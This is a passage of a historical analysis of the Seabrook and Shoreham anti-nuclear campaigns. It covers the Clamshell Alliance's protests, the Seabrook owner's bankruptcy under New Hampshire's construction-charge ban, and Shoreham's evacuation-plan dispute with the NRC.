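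About 18,000 to 20,000 people came, making the rally the largest anti-nuclear demonstration in the country up to that time. Many members were still furious, and some accused the leaders of elitism or even of working for the police. Leerer defends the decision, arguing that the Alliance had promised to let communities decide their own future and so couldn't invade one that had asked it not to come. She is more critical of the group's fixation on occupations. She thinks some people came looking for another Woodstock and neglected the duller work of keeping their neighbours' support.

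The neighbours seem to have liked the rally. Katz and Hunt (1984), in *Nonviolent Protest and Third Party Public Opinion*, surveyed 144 people in the area by telephone over the following two weeks. Their results included:

| Question | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Were the Alliance's recent actions violent or peaceful? | 83% mostly peaceful, none mostly violent |
| Does the Alliance have a legitimate grievance? | 75% agreed, 10% disagreed |
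| Did the actions help or hurt its cause? | 58% helped, 17% hurt |
| Did the actions make local people more opposed to the plant? | 42% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| Do you favour or oppose the plant? | 38% opposed, 29% in favour, 33% neutral |

Katz and Hunt's survey can't establish their conclusion that the protest influenced local opinion, because they had no earlier survey of the same area for comparison. Asking people whether their neighbours have changed their minds is a poor substitute. People who had been in contact with the Alliance were more likely to consider its protest legitimate, but sympathisers may have been more willing to talk to it. The survey is better evidence that a peaceful, legal protest didn't alienate local people.

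A week after the rally, the NRC again halted construction. Demonstrators had just protested outside its meetings and may have had some influence. But the issue was still the cooling system, which environmentalists and the Environmental Protection Agency had been fighting over since before the big occupation.

### The split and the attempts of 1979 and 1980

The Alliance never recovered from the argument over the rally. Its congress in January 1979 considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March more than 150 members spent a weekend discussing how to make decisions. Downey, who was there, describes them cheering and hugging when they agreed, by consensus, that a 90 per cent majority could settle a deadlock.

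The dispute about fences continued despite the new rule. In June some members proposed an occupation with fence-cutting, helmets and gas masks, but they couldn't win enough support. They formed their own group, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which later allowed decisions by a 75 per cent majority.

The Coalition first tried to take the site in October 1979. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people faced about 400 police officers, who used clubs, tear gas and fire hoses. According to the Alliance's own history, the protesters pulled down fences and entered the site, but Downey writes that the police kept them out. McKibben (1979) reported in *Seabrook Protest* just afterwards that the fence was intact.

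Some protesters claimed a moral victory because television had shown the police using clubs and dogs. Arnie Alpert, a former Clamshell staff member, disagrees in NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, writing that this time the state came across better than the demonstrators, who had brought shields, bolt-cutters and grappling hooks. Thomson had also lost office by then, and his more moderate successor, Hugh Gallen, was a less useful opponent.

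A second attempt in May 1980 went worse. About 1,500 people came on the first day, but only about 300 remained by the fourth. Controlling the protesters cost New Hampshire more than $500,000, about half as much as 15 earlier peaceful protests combined, according to the Michigan Daily's *Militants leave Seabrook plant* (1980). The confrontation did little to the plant. A company spokesman admitted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest* that financing worried the company more than demonstrations did. In March, high interest rates had forced it to lay off 2,500 construction workers.

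By early 1982 the Coalition had stopped meeting and the Alliance had dwindled. Smaller protests continued, and in 1989 more than 1,000 people used ladders to climb the fences. One reactor entered commercial service in 1990, but the company had already cancelled the other.

### The Stock Exchange blockade

While the Coalition was fighting over the fence, other campaigners targeted the industry's funding. On 29 October 1979, the fiftieth anniversary of the Wall Street crash, protesters blocked the entrances to the New York Stock Exchange. Police arrested 1,045 of them, nearly six times the number arrested at the second Seabrook occupation. About 100 groups took part. Renny Cushing, a Clamshell founder, had the idea, and Clamshell members produced the handbooks, but Downey credits a New York group, the SHAD Alliance, with organising the action.

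Of the campaign's large protests, this one came closest to private politics, because it targeted the people who financed reactors and didn't ask a regulator for anything. Clamshell members also pressured the Bank of Boston, an investor in Seabrook, and tried to win over utility shareholders. It is hard to tell whether any of this changed a lender's mind, because investors already had plenty of other reasons to be nervous. Wasserman lists the Wall Street protests among the reasons reactors went unbuilt, but he doesn't name an investor who withdrew because of them.

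### What the campaign left to later movements

The Alliance's influence on how Americans protest is clearer than its influence on reactor construction. Kauffman writes that by the end of the 1980s its combination of affinity groups, consensus and a council of spokespeople was the usual structure for direct action in the United States. According to the University of California Press, Barbara Epstein's history of the period traces the same approach from Clamshell and Abalone into the peace, environmental, feminist and gay rights movements. Alpert also sees its influence in the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and in Occupy Wall Street.

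Kauffman thinks later movements should have dropped consensus. She argues that it works in small groups, but that in large ones it favours people with unlimited free time and lets a few cranks or infiltrators block everyone else. She says that even in 1977 the spokespeople spent most of their time on the site discussing minor issues. Participants remember that weekend much more warmly, and Downey quotes one who was amazed at how consistently they reached complete agreement.

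Both may be right. Consensus was slow, but it probably helped people who barely knew each other stay together for two weeks in the armories. They had already agreed to refuse bail and wait. The method failed the following year, when members disagreed about what to do and had a deadline.

### Did the occupations help stop reactors?

Wasserman makes the largest claim for the campaign, writing that the Seabrook demonstrations were "key to keeping nearly 880 US reactors unbuilt". He gets roughly that number by subtracting the number of reactors that ran from President Nixon's goal of 1,000 by 2000. This assumes that companies would otherwise have built every reactor in Nixon's target.

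The industry was also in trouble before most Americans had heard of the Alliance. In May 1977 Daniel Ford, director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, told Time that he was impressed by the occupation but that it was "like beating a dead horse". Irwin Bupp of Harvard Business School said there was already a moratorium for all practical purposes. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that the decline helped cause the protests, because financial trouble in the early 1970s led politicians and the industry to defend nuclear power more openly, which gave people a visible target and a sense of injustice. If so, protests and cancellations could have increased together without the protests having much effect.

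According to Publishers Weekly, Henry Bedford concludes in *Seabrook Station*, his history of the plant, that citizens' groups failed to prevent licensing because they lacked money, scientific expertise and political power. Tom Wellock, a historian at the NRC, gave the protesters more credit, telling the Boston Globe that the Alliance had made nuclear power a national issue and that the movement's influence on policymakers "certainly mattered". He had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters, since he worked for the agency they were fighting.

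These views are compatible, because a campaign can fail to stop one plant and still make the next one harder to build. A case history is better for testing the direct effect than the indirect one, because it can establish who made each decision and what reasons they gave. At Seabrook, regulators halted work over the cooling system, and the company cut back when it ran short of money. No occupation stopped construction for long. But a single case can't show how much public support nuclear power would have had without the protests. The size of a protest also doesn't predict its result. Seabrook opened after thousands of arrests, while Northeast Utilities cancelled Montague, where the famous protest was by one man with a crowbar.

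The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 shows how hard the indirect effect is to measure. In Waging Nonviolence's *45 years after Three Mile Island, we need a ‘No Nukes’ comeback*, Alpert argues that the Seabrook protests had laid the groundwork for the public's reaction. Wasserman says that without the protests the accident might have received only a few paragraphs in local papers. That is hard to believe of a meltdown, but the Alliance did give reporters someone to call. Alpert was in its office when a national news agency phoned for a comment, and he remembers that the resulting story set his view of reactor safety against that of Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb.

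If the protests contributed to the company's later bankruptcy, they most plausibly did so through the 1978 election for governor. Jeff Brummer, another Clamshell founder, worked to make Seabrook's financing the main issue. Thomson lost, largely because he had supported charging customers for the unfinished plant, and Gallen signed the 1979 ban on those charges. The occupations had helped make Seabrook famous by then, but their electricity bills also gave voters a simpler reason to object.

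## Case history: Seabrook's financing and the bankruptcy of its owner

Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), which was building the Seabrook plant, came within weeks of bankruptcy in 1984 and filed for it in January 1988, when it had a finished reactor but no licence to run it. Occupations of the site never stopped construction for long. Campaigners contributed to the company's financial trouble mainly by helping to bring about a state law on electricity bills, though their contribution is hard to separate from the effects of high interest rates and the company's own decisions.

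### A large plant for a small company

Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH) supplied electricity to about three-quarters of the state's population. By 1972 it had settled on building two large reactors at Seabrook, and it planned to own half the project, with other New England utilities owning the rest. *Seabrook: A Case Study in Mismanagement* (Bupp, 1985) describes the choice of nuclear power as uncontroversial at the time. PSNH's staff expected demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, and the company already owned small stakes in two reliable reactors, for which it had paid only about $10 million.

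Bupp gives the original cost of Seabrook as roughly $900 million. PSNH's half would have been $450 million, which was a lot for the company but within its means. Lemieux's company history, *Public Service Company of New Hampshire*, has a higher starting figure of $1.3 billion. The estimates then rose almost every year:

| Date | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| Early 1970s | $0.9–1.3 billion |
| 1976 | $2 billion |
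| March 1979 | $2.6 billion |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion |
| End of 1981 | $3.6 billion |
| December 1982 | $5.25 billion |
| March 1984 | $9 billion |
| Final cost, one reactor only | $6.6 billion |

All but the last figure are for two reactors. The owners therefore paid five to seven times the original estimate for one reactor instead of two.

PSNH eventually cut its share of Seabrook to about 36 per cent, but even that was more than it could afford. By the end of 1987 it had put $1.77 billion into the first reactor, nearly four times its 1983 revenue.

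### The cooling-water dispute

To get rid of the plant's waste heat, PSNH planned to dig two tunnels, each 19 feet across, that would draw in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day and return it about 40°F warmer. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, a group of local residents founded in 1969, argued that the warm water would harm shellfish and other marine life. The alternative was 500-foot cooling towers, but federal nuclear regulators had rejected those in 1972 because they would spread a salty mist.

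The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to approve the tunnels, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its construction permit depend on that approval. The dispute went as follows:

- **June 1975:** John McGlennon, the EPA's regional administrator, approved the tunnels. The NRC issued the construction permit a year later.
- **November 1976:** McGlennon reversed his decision. The NRC withdrew the permit early in 1977, and work stopped.
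- **June 1977:** Douglas Costle, the new head of the EPA, overruled McGlennon. Work resumed on 1 August.
- **February 1978:** A federal court threw out Costle's decision because he had used evidence that the opponents had no chance to cross-examine.
- **July 1978:** The NRC voted two to one to suspend construction from 21 July.
- **August 1978:** Costle approved the tunnels again, and work resumed on 10 August.
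- **May 1979:** The court rejected the opponents' remaining objections in the First Circuit's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979).

Bupp's claim that the dispute paralysed the project for three years seems too strong. Work stopped for roughly half a year in 1977 and for three weeks in 1978. In between, according to Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga*, the company built as fast as it could, reasoning that a more complete plant would be harder to stop. It did so despite the NRC's warning that it might be wasting its money. The cost estimate had also reached $2 billion during 1976, before the first stoppage, although uncertainty about the tunnels may have slowed the project earlier.

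The League got these results by calling expert witnesses and challenging the EPA's procedures. According to *Time*, neither Governor Meldrim Thomson nor the Clamshell Alliance influenced when construction stopped and started. But in Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League*, the League's lawyer recalls "unbelievable support" from the Alliance during the case.

### The fight over construction charges

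PSNH's customers began paying for the unfinished plant in May 1978, when the state's public utility commission allowed $111 million of construction work in progress (CWIP) into the rate base. The sum covered four power projects, but most of it was for Seabrook. Bupp reports that the commission raised rates by 20 per cent and that Seabrook accounted for half of the increase, but he dates the increase to 1977.

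Opponents of the charge tried both the legislature and the courts. Legislators had introduced a bill against CWIP in 1977, and they later passed a ban, which Thomson vetoed. Meanwhile, the Legislative Utility Consumers' Council challenged the commission's order in the state Supreme Court and lost in 1979. *In re Public Service Company of New Hampshire* (Souter, 1984) later summarised the ruling as holding that the commission had the discretion to treat a plant as "used and useful" while it was still under construction.

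By then Thomson had lost the 1978 election for governor to Hugh Gallen, who campaigned against CWIP with bumper stickers that read "Whip CWIP — Vote Gallen". Valley News attributes Thomson's defeat to his support for CWIP and a general weariness with his persona.

Gallen signed the ban, which took effect on 7 May 1979. It kept all costs of unfinished construction out of electricity rates until a plant was serving customers. Some state senators had tried to amend it to protect PSNH's half-share of Seabrook, but their colleagues voted the amendments down. Batchelder (1988) wrote in *In re Public Service Co*, a later ruling on the law, that legislators knew they were moving the risk of failure from customers to investors, and that customers would pay more in the end if the plant succeeded.

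### Borrowing to pay the interest

Under the ban, PSNH's return on Seabrook was only an accounting allowance, which brought in no cash until the plant ran. In 1980 the company reported a profit of $60 million after counting $72 million of this allowance as income. Without the allowance, it would have lost $12 million. It still paid $48 million in dividends.

The gap grew as construction continued. Public Service Company of New Hampshire's *1983 Annual Report to Shareowners* (1984) shows a profit of $152 million, including a $137 million allowance, and cash dividends of $104 million. If customers had paid the allowance as it arose, their bills for that year would have been about 30 per cent higher, ignoring taxes.

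PSNH covered the shortfall by selling shares and borrowing. It used some of the new money to pay interest and dividends on the money it had already raised. The average number of shares outstanding rose from 12.6 million in 1979 to 34 million in 1983.

Borrowing was also becoming more expensive. Interest rates were high for everyone in the early 1980s, but PSNH's investors had reason to ask for even more because, under the CWIP ban, they would lose their money if Seabrook never opened. The commission accepted this and allowed the company a higher rate of return in 1980. The terms of PSNH's main mortgage raised its borrowing costs further by preventing it from issuing many more of its safest bonds until Seabrook had an operating licence, so it turned to second-mortgage bonds and unsecured debt. Some of its old bonds paid less than 5 per cent, but its newer debt paid between 12 and 18 per cent.

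PSNH had anticipated some of this. In March 1979 it announced that it would sell part of its half-share, and a group of Massachusetts municipal utilities offered to buy 14 per cent of the project. After the accident at Three Mile Island later that month, the group cut its offer to 6 per cent and most other buyers withdrew, so PSNH kept 36 per cent.

Bupp argues that by 1980 the managers were "liquidating their company in order to finish Seabrook". He thinks cancelling the project then would have been painful but probably not fatal.

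### The crisis of 1984

In March 1984 PSNH put the cost of the two reactors at $9 billion, about 75 per cent more than the estimate 16 months earlier. Its banks had promised up to $160 million in credit but now wanted the company to find additional backing first. PSNH warned that it might have to file for bankruptcy within three weeks.

The utility stopped construction on 18 April and laid off 5,200 of the 6,200 workers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook partners try to find money to finish plant's Unit 1*. The next day it suspended its dividend, which it had paid every quarter since 1946. Its shares fell to $4, from about $20 the year before. The other owners agreed to pay $5 million a week to maintain and guard the site.

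By May PSNH was in default to its banks. In June the investment firm Merrill Lynch sold $90 million of short-term loans to rescue it. The banks also postponed about $50 million in repayments, and some agreed to lend another $35 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). The owners then voted to restart work on the first reactor in July.

The owners had already given up on the second reactor. New Hampshire's commission had tried to halt it in 1982, but PSNH sued and won in the state Supreme Court. In August 1983 Connecticut's regulators told the state's utilities to withdraw from the project's second reactor. PSNH could still block a cancellation, because the owners' agreement required approval by holders of 80 per cent of the shares. It dropped its opposition on 30 March 1984, after most of its partners had turned against the reactor. By then PSNH had spent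 $316 million on it.

In June 1984 the state Supreme Court made that loss harder to recover with its ruling on another cancelled reactor, Pilgrim 2 in Massachusetts, in which PSNH had invested $16 million. The company argued that the CWIP law no longer applied once a plant's owners had abandoned it, because construction had ended and was therefore "completed". Souter, the former state attorney general and by then a judge, replied that on this reading "three walls open to the sky" would count as a completed building, and ruled that PSNH could not charge its customers for Pilgrim 2.

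This ruling may have helped keep the Seabrook project going. If PSNH abandoned the first reactor, it would be left with more than $1 billion in costs that it could not recover from its customers, but if it finished the reactor, it could start charging them. The law, which opponents of the plant had supported to protect customers from paying for a failure, therefore gave the company a strong reason to finish the reactor.

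### The last appeal and the filing

PSNH finished the first reactor in 1986, after the state Supreme Court had voted three to two to approve a large bond sale, but it still needed an operating licence. The emergency zone around the plant included part of Massachusetts, where the governor and several towns resisted the evacuation plans. One of those towns, Newburyport, took down the sirens meant to warn residents. An NRC appeal board then stopped the plant from running even at low power, according to a trade newspaper attached to Backus (1988), *SAPL Response to Appeal Board Memorandum and Order of January 29, 1988*.

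The plant's cost was meanwhile rising by $50 million a month, although construction had ended. In August 1987 PSNH asked for an emergency rate increase of 15 per cent. It wanted the commission to count part of its Seabrook investment towards the rate base and allow a return equal to its cost of debt:

*$464.5 million × 15.28% = $71 million a year*

The commission believed the company needed the money but that the CWIP law prohibited the increase. It considered leaving Seabrook out of the rate base and raising the return on the remaining assets. That would have required a 52 per cent pre-tax return on equity, and the commission thought doing so would merely get around the law.

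PSNH missed an interest payment to its bondholders in October, and by December it was trying to stop creditors from forcing it into bankruptcy. Its last hope was to persuade the state Supreme Court that the CWIP law was unconstitutional in these circumstances.

The court ruled unanimously against PSNH on 26 January 1988. "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout," Batchelder wrote. He explained that the Constitution entitles investors to a return that reflects their risk but doesn't guarantee that a utility will stay solvent. PSNH's investors had received a higher return because they carried the risk that Seabrook might not run. Now that the risk had materialised, they wanted customers to carry it.

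PSNH filed for bankruptcy two days later. It was the first investor-owned utility to do so since the Great Depression.

Opponents then cited the bankruptcy to challenge the licence. The NRC had stopped checking whether regulated utilities could afford to run a reactor safely, because it assumed state regulators would always allow them enough revenue. Backus, the League's lawyer, argued that the NRC couldn't assume this about a bankrupt company and asked for a hearing on its finances. The argument was reasonable, but it didn't stop the plant from opening.

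### Why PSNH went bankrupt

According to the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Appeal of Richards* (1991), the company attributed its bankruptcy to the size of its investment in Seabrook, the delay in licensing, and the CWIP law.

Bupp, who blames both regulators and managers, considers the managers' decisions from about 1980 the most costly. PSNH kept building and paying dividends while owners of other half-built reactors were abandoning theirs. He adds that Seabrook's published cost estimates had been optimistic targets for the builders. In January 1984, one of the state's commissioners found the management deficient and wanted to cut PSNH's permitted return. Batchelder pointed out that PSNH went ahead despite knowing about the state's CWIP ban, when utilities in states without one were cancelling reactors.

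High interest rates made the mistake much more expensive. In March 1984, PSNH estimated that the first reactor would cost $4.6 billion, about a third of which was financing costs during construction. At those interest rates, any delay was expensive, regardless of who caused it.

Weak demand for electricity seems to have hurt PSNH's sales less than one might expect. The company had once predicted that sales would grow by 7 per cent a year. They fell slightly in 1981 and 1982 but rose by 3.6 per cent in 1983. Weak demand probably did more harm by making shares of the plant hard to sell. Maine's regulators, for example, ordered one of the smaller owners to sell part of its stake because that owner didn't need the power.

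Opponents seem to have had a fairly small effect on construction costs. The cooling-water dispute ended in 1979, when the estimate for both reactors was still under $3 billion. The largest jump, from $5.25 billion to $9 billion, came when hardly anyone was still contesting the construction permits. In its annual report, the company attributed 81 per cent of that increase to delay, but it blamed the delay on slow construction of the first reactor and the owners' decision to slow down the second. The NRC's changing rules also added to the cost. Campaigners may have influenced those rules, but their influence can't be measured from Seabrook's accounts.

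Opponents had much more effect once the reactor was finished. Lemieux puts the plant's cost at $4.5 billion when construction ended in 1986 and $6.6 billion when it reached full operation in 1990. Nearly a third of the final cost built up while the owners waited to run the plant. Intervenors contributed to that wait, but they depended heavily on Massachusetts officials, who could withhold cooperation in a way a private group could not.

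The CWIP law greatly reduced the cash PSNH collected. If customers had paid the accounting allowance as it arose, the company would have collected up to $385 million between 1980 and 1983, more than four times the 1984 rescue loans, and might well have survived. But the law had much less effect on the cost of building the plant than on who would pay if the project went wrong. The managers' decision to keep building probably did the most damage, and the law made that damage much more likely to bankrupt the company.

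The anti-nuclear movement's share of the credit for the law's effect is a matter of judgement. Clamshell members campaigned on Seabrook's financing, but consumer advocates fought the charge in court, legislators wrote the ban, and the voters who elected Gallen had a direct interest in lower bills.

### Who paid for the reactor

The bankruptcy didn't stop Seabrook. The reactor went into full operation in August 1990, and PSNH's customers paid for much of it after all.

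Northeast Utilities, a Connecticut company, won the contest to take over PSNH. Under an agreement it signed with New Hampshire in November 1989, it would pay $2.3 billion, and PSNH's basic rates would rise by 5.5 per cent a year for seven years, or about 45 per cent in total. The first rise took effect on 1 January 1990, more than seven months before the reactor was in full operation, though the money went into escrow while the takeover was pending.

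The CWIP law could not protect customers from these increases, because it kept Seabrook's cost out of their bills only until the plant was running. Customers did get some relief. In 1984 PSNH had expected to need to raise rates by about 65 per cent when the first reactor opened, and the commission thought its usual method of setting rates would probably have produced higher bills than the agreement did.

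Three shareholders appealed against the rates in the deal because they thought them too low, and a customers' group, represented by Backus, appealed because it thought them too high. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire dismissed both appeals in 1991.

Shareholders had already lost most of their money by 1984, when the share price fell to $4. Lenders had a long wait, since PSNH didn't leave bankruptcy until May 1991. It became a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities a year later. In the late 1990s, PSNH was still arguing with regulators over recovering $800 million of old costs from customers, who complained that their rates were among the highest in the country.

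Some smaller owners fared just as badly. New Hampshire Electric Cooperative, which belonged to its customers, owned about 2 per cent of Seabrook. It defaulted on nearly $200 million in federal loans and filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Gary McCool, a member, had led opposition to the investment and warned that it could ruin the cooperative. The cooperative's manager told RE Magazine, "I wish we'd paid a little more attention to him."

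In 2002 Northeast Utilities and other owners sold 88 per cent of the plant for $836 million, a small fraction of what the plant had cost to build. The buyer, a Florida company now called NextEra, still runs the reactor and describes it as a "low-cost producer of electricity".

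## Case history: Shoreham and the evacuation plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished building a reactor at Shoreham, New York, in 1984. It agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar seven weeks before receiving a full operating licence in April 1989, and the reactor never supplied electricity to customers.

The Shoreham reactor closed even though its owner survived and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually licensed it. Suffolk County and New York State's refusal to help plan an evacuation is the usual explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Massachusetts also refused to plan for Seabrook. The NRC licensed that reactor too, and it opened even though its owner went bankrupt.

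### Early plans and early opponents

LILCO was an investor-owned utility with about a million customers. When it announced the plant in April 1966, it expected to spend about $65 million, according to News 12, a Long Island television channel. *Nuclear Waste* (Bolger and Twarowski, 2009) gives the first estimate as $70 million. In 1968 LILCO enlarged the reactor from 540 to 820 megawatts and raised the estimate to $217 million. It expected to open the plant in 1975 but was still building it in 1979, by which time the estimate was $1.5 billion, according to Molloy University's *A Timeline of Energy on Long Island*. LILCO put the final cost at $5.6 billion, a figure the New York State Comptroller repeats. That is about 26 times the 1968 estimate, ignoring inflation.

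Some of the increase came from design changes that the NRC ordered. A 1984 state audit also blamed "gross mismanagement" that began almost at the start of the project. LILCO passed some of the cost on to customers during construction, through a series of rate increases that New York's public utility commission granted from 1974, based partly on Shoreham's construction costs. New Hampshire, by contrast, passed a ban in 1979 on charging customers for plants still under construction.

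The early opponents came from Lloyd Harbor, another Long Island community, where they defeated a proposed LILCO project in 1970. The Lloyd Harbor Study Group also intervened against Shoreham's construction permit and cross-examined LILCO's witnesses, according to a court ruling in Roberts's White House file, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986). Federal regulators held 70 hearings over three years and issued the permit in 1973. The county government supported LILCO at this stage. The county executive urged regulators in 1970 to approve the plant immediately, as LILCO (1983) later reminded them in a legal brief.

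On 3 June 1979, about two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, some 15,000 people protested at the Shoreham plant. The SHAD Alliance led the protest and also organised that autumn's blockade of the New York Stock Exchange. Police arrested 571 people by News 12's count, though other accounts say more than 600. Many of those arrested had climbed the fence.

The protest did not quickly turn the county against the plant, and county officials kept working with LILCO for more than two years afterward. Mike Dawidziak, a political consultant who advised the opponents without pay, told News 12 that the arrests brought good publicity but the campaign only began to change officials' minds when it entered electoral politics. Activists went door to door and ran candidates for the county legislature. Nora Bredes, who led the Shoreham Opponents Coalition, later won a seat. By Dawidziak's count,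 the legislature went from 16–2 in favour of the plant to 17–1 against it.

### The rule after Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC licensed reactors to operate without requiring a plan to protect people outside the plant. The utility and local governments coordinated badly during the accident, and Congress responded in 1980 by making such a plan a condition of an operating licence. The First Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988) says that either a state or local emergency plan had to comply with the NRC's guidelines, or a "State, local, or utility plan" had to give reasonable assurance that the plant would not endanger the public.

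The NRC issued its own rule that August. It would not grant an operating licence unless it found reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency. *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Buckley, 1991) describes the two zones that a plan had to cover. The plan had to provide for sheltering or evacuating people within about ten miles of the plant, and for keeping contaminated food and milk off the market within about fifty miles. The NRC judged each plan against sixteen standards.

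The rule gave local officials leverage over nuclear safety, which federal law otherwise barred them from regulating. States and counties controlled the police, roads and schools that an evacuation would need. If they refused to take part, the NRC would have trouble finding that anyone "will" carry out the plan.

It isn't clear that anyone in Washington meant to create this veto point. Congress had mentioned utility plans, but the NRC's rule did not cover what should happen if a utility had to write a plan alone.

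### Suffolk County withdraws

Suffolk County approved a general plan for radiation emergencies in 1978. In 1981 it agreed to write a new one for Shoreham, with LILCO paying the expected cost of $245,000. In February 1982 the county said it would return LILCO's first payment of $150,000, citing an apparent conflict of interest, and commissioned its own plan.

The new study cost about $600,000, according to Suffolk County (1983). County legislators held eight days of hearings on the draft in January 1983 and visited Three Mile Island. On 17 February they voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and that the county would not adopt one. They argued that even preparing a plan would mislead people into thinking they were safe.

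Long Island's geography made this easy to believe. The island is long and narrow, its roads are often jammed, and people living east of the plant would have to travel towards it to reach the mainland by road. "What are we going to tell them, swim for it?" Dawidziak asked. Supporters of the plant thought the danger was exaggerated. Stephen Musolino, a radiation specialist at the nearby Brookhaven National Laboratory who lived close to the plant, argued that a release could take days to develop, giving people plenty of time to leave, even on foot.

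LILCO argued that the legislators had made up their minds before the hearings. It said the county's consultants had not written anywhere in their draft that planning was impossible. The state's emergency staff had also reviewed a plan that LILCO completed after the county pulled out, and accepted it after some changes. LILCO mocked one legislator for asking whether the reactor's fuel was more like high-octane or regular petrol. It was not a neutral critic, but if it was right about the consultants' draft, the conclusion that no plan could work came from the politicians rather than the experts.

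Six days after the vote, the county asked the NRC to end the licensing case. It argued that the NRC's rules required local preparedness and that Shoreham had none and never would, so the NRC could not issue a licence. LILCO replied that this argument would allow any county to close a reactor, even one already running, by declining to plan for an accident. In LILCO's view, the county was treating who wrote the plan as more important than whether it would work.

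Governor Mario Cuomo appointed an independent commission to study the dispute. After reviewing its results, he announced that the state would not adopt a plan either.

### LILCO's substitute plan

LILCO then proposed to run the evacuation itself. Its four-volume plan covered an evacuation area of 160 square miles and relied on more than 1,300 employees and consultants. They would sound 89 sirens, broadcast instructions and post 193 traffic guides at 147 points. They would also make a two-mile stretch of road one-way and block some lanes with company vehicles to make room for cars joining the main routes. LILCO would oversee reception centres for more than 100,000 people.

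The state, the county and the town of Southampton objected that a private company had no right to carry out the evacuation plan. Federal emergency officials said they couldn't tell whether the plan was workable until someone settled that legal question. The chairman of the NRC's licensing board urged the parties to take it to the state courts.

In February 1985 Justice Geiler, a New York trial judge, ruled against LILCO. The company had argued that, like any citizen, it could do whatever the law did not forbid, and that it would not be exercising government power because it would not force anyone to obey. Geiler answered that a corporation has only the powers that the state gives it, and no statute allowed LILCO to manage a public emergency. He also doubted that the plan was free of coercion, since a company truck blocking a lane of the expressway would leave drivers little choice. But he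 left open whether the state and county had neglected their own duty to protect residents, and suggested that LILCO could bring a separate case about that.

After the ruling, LILCO was not allowed to carry out its own evacuation plan, and the governments with the authority to conduct an evacuation would not plan one. According to the head of the county legislature, the NRC's licensing and appeal boards had both denied LILCO a licence by early 1986.

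### Low-power tests, a hurricane and an exercise

LILCO could still test the reactor, because the NRC did not require an off-site emergency plan for running at up to 5 per cent of full power. The commissioners had voted unanimously in late 1984 to let LILCO load fuel. The company ran the tests in the summer of 1985, producing about as much energy as two days at full power. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later ran the authority that took over the plant, called the low-power licence a great mistake because the tests contaminated a clean building. LILCO later reported paying $965 million for decommissioning, closure and property costs, but did not specify in that total how much the contamination added.

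On 27 September 1985 Hurricane Gloria cut power to two-thirds of LILCO's customers, some of them for more than eleven days. The company's chairman, William Catacosinos, was on holiday in Italy and stayed there. Many people concluded that a company that couldn't restore power shouldn't be running an evacuation. Kessel, who was then working for Cuomo, thinks the storm was the decisive event and prompted the governor's activism against Shoreham.

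Kessel's account can't be quite right, because Cuomo had refused to adopt a plan well before the storm. In a 1984 *Newsday* poll, nearly two-thirds of Long Islanders already thought Shoreham should not operate. Gloria probably mattered more because it turned people against LILCO itself. The year after the storm, the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority to close Shoreham and replace LILCO with a public utility. The law allowed the authority to buy any or all of LILCO's shares and property.

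The NRC scheduled an exercise of LILCO's plan for 13 February 1986. The state and county would not take part, so federal employees were to play their officials. The county legislature responded by making it a crime to play a county official in such a test without its permission.

This was awkward for the White House because in October 1984, less than a month before the presidential election, President Reagan had written to a Long Island congressman that his administration did not favour imposing federal authority over local objections to an evacuation plan. Roberts advised that the letter should not stop the Justice Department from challenging the county's law. He reasoned that the county was resisting any plan at all, whereas the letter was about overruling objections to a particular plan.

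The exercise could not have shown whether an evacuation would work. Observers were to inspect facilities, plans and communications without involving the public, and the federal actors were told not to make decisions or take command. The exercise could test LILCO's ability to brief county officials, but not what those officials would do.

Lochbaum (2012) writes in *Fission Stories #74* that LILCO eventually persuaded the Federal Emergency Management Agency that it could evacuate people in time, but that by then it was too late to save the plant.

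### The NRC changes its rule

In 1986 the NRC's commissioners rejected the idea that the county's refusal made LILCO's plan inadequate as a matter of law. They reasoned that if a serious accident happened, state and county officials would have to help, and would use LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This reasoning, which became known as the realism doctrine, also offered a way around Geiler's ruling, since LILCO would not need the power to direct traffic if the police could be expected to do it.

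The NRC wrote the doctrine into its rules in 1987. When a government's refusal was the main reason a plan fell short, the NRC would assume that officials would do their best in an emergency. It could also presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan. A state could rebut this presumption, for example by offering a workable plan of its own, but it would then be conceding that planning was possible.

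Massachusetts, New York and Suffolk County challenged the new rule together and lost in 1988. The First Circuit found it reasonable to expect that officials who opposed a plant would still use the only available plan in an actual emergency.

The first half of the doctrine seems sound, since it is hard to imagine a county's police ignoring a nuclear accident on principle. The second half is weaker because willing officials would still need training. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule also assumed local governments would have the resources to carry out a utility's plan. The judges did not read the rule that way, and left opponents free to contest how the NRC applied it to a particular plant.

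### The racketeering suit

In March 1987, Suffolk County also sued LILCO under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a federal law that is aimed mainly at organised crime and triples a winner's damages. The county and several customers who joined the suit accused LILCO of repeatedly lying to the state's public utility commission about construction progress and the plant's opening date in order to win higher rates.

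In December 1988 a jury found that LILCO and its former president, Wilfred Uhl, had committed fraud in three of the eight rate proceedings at issue. The Second Circuit's opinion in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Company* (1990) puts the county's damages at $7.6 million, or about $22.9 million after tripling. But Judge Jack Weinstein, who had thought the county's evidence was weak, set the verdict aside in February 1989. He held that Congress had not meant the racketeering law to apply to state regulation of electricity prices. The Second Circuit upheld the result in 1990 for different reasons.

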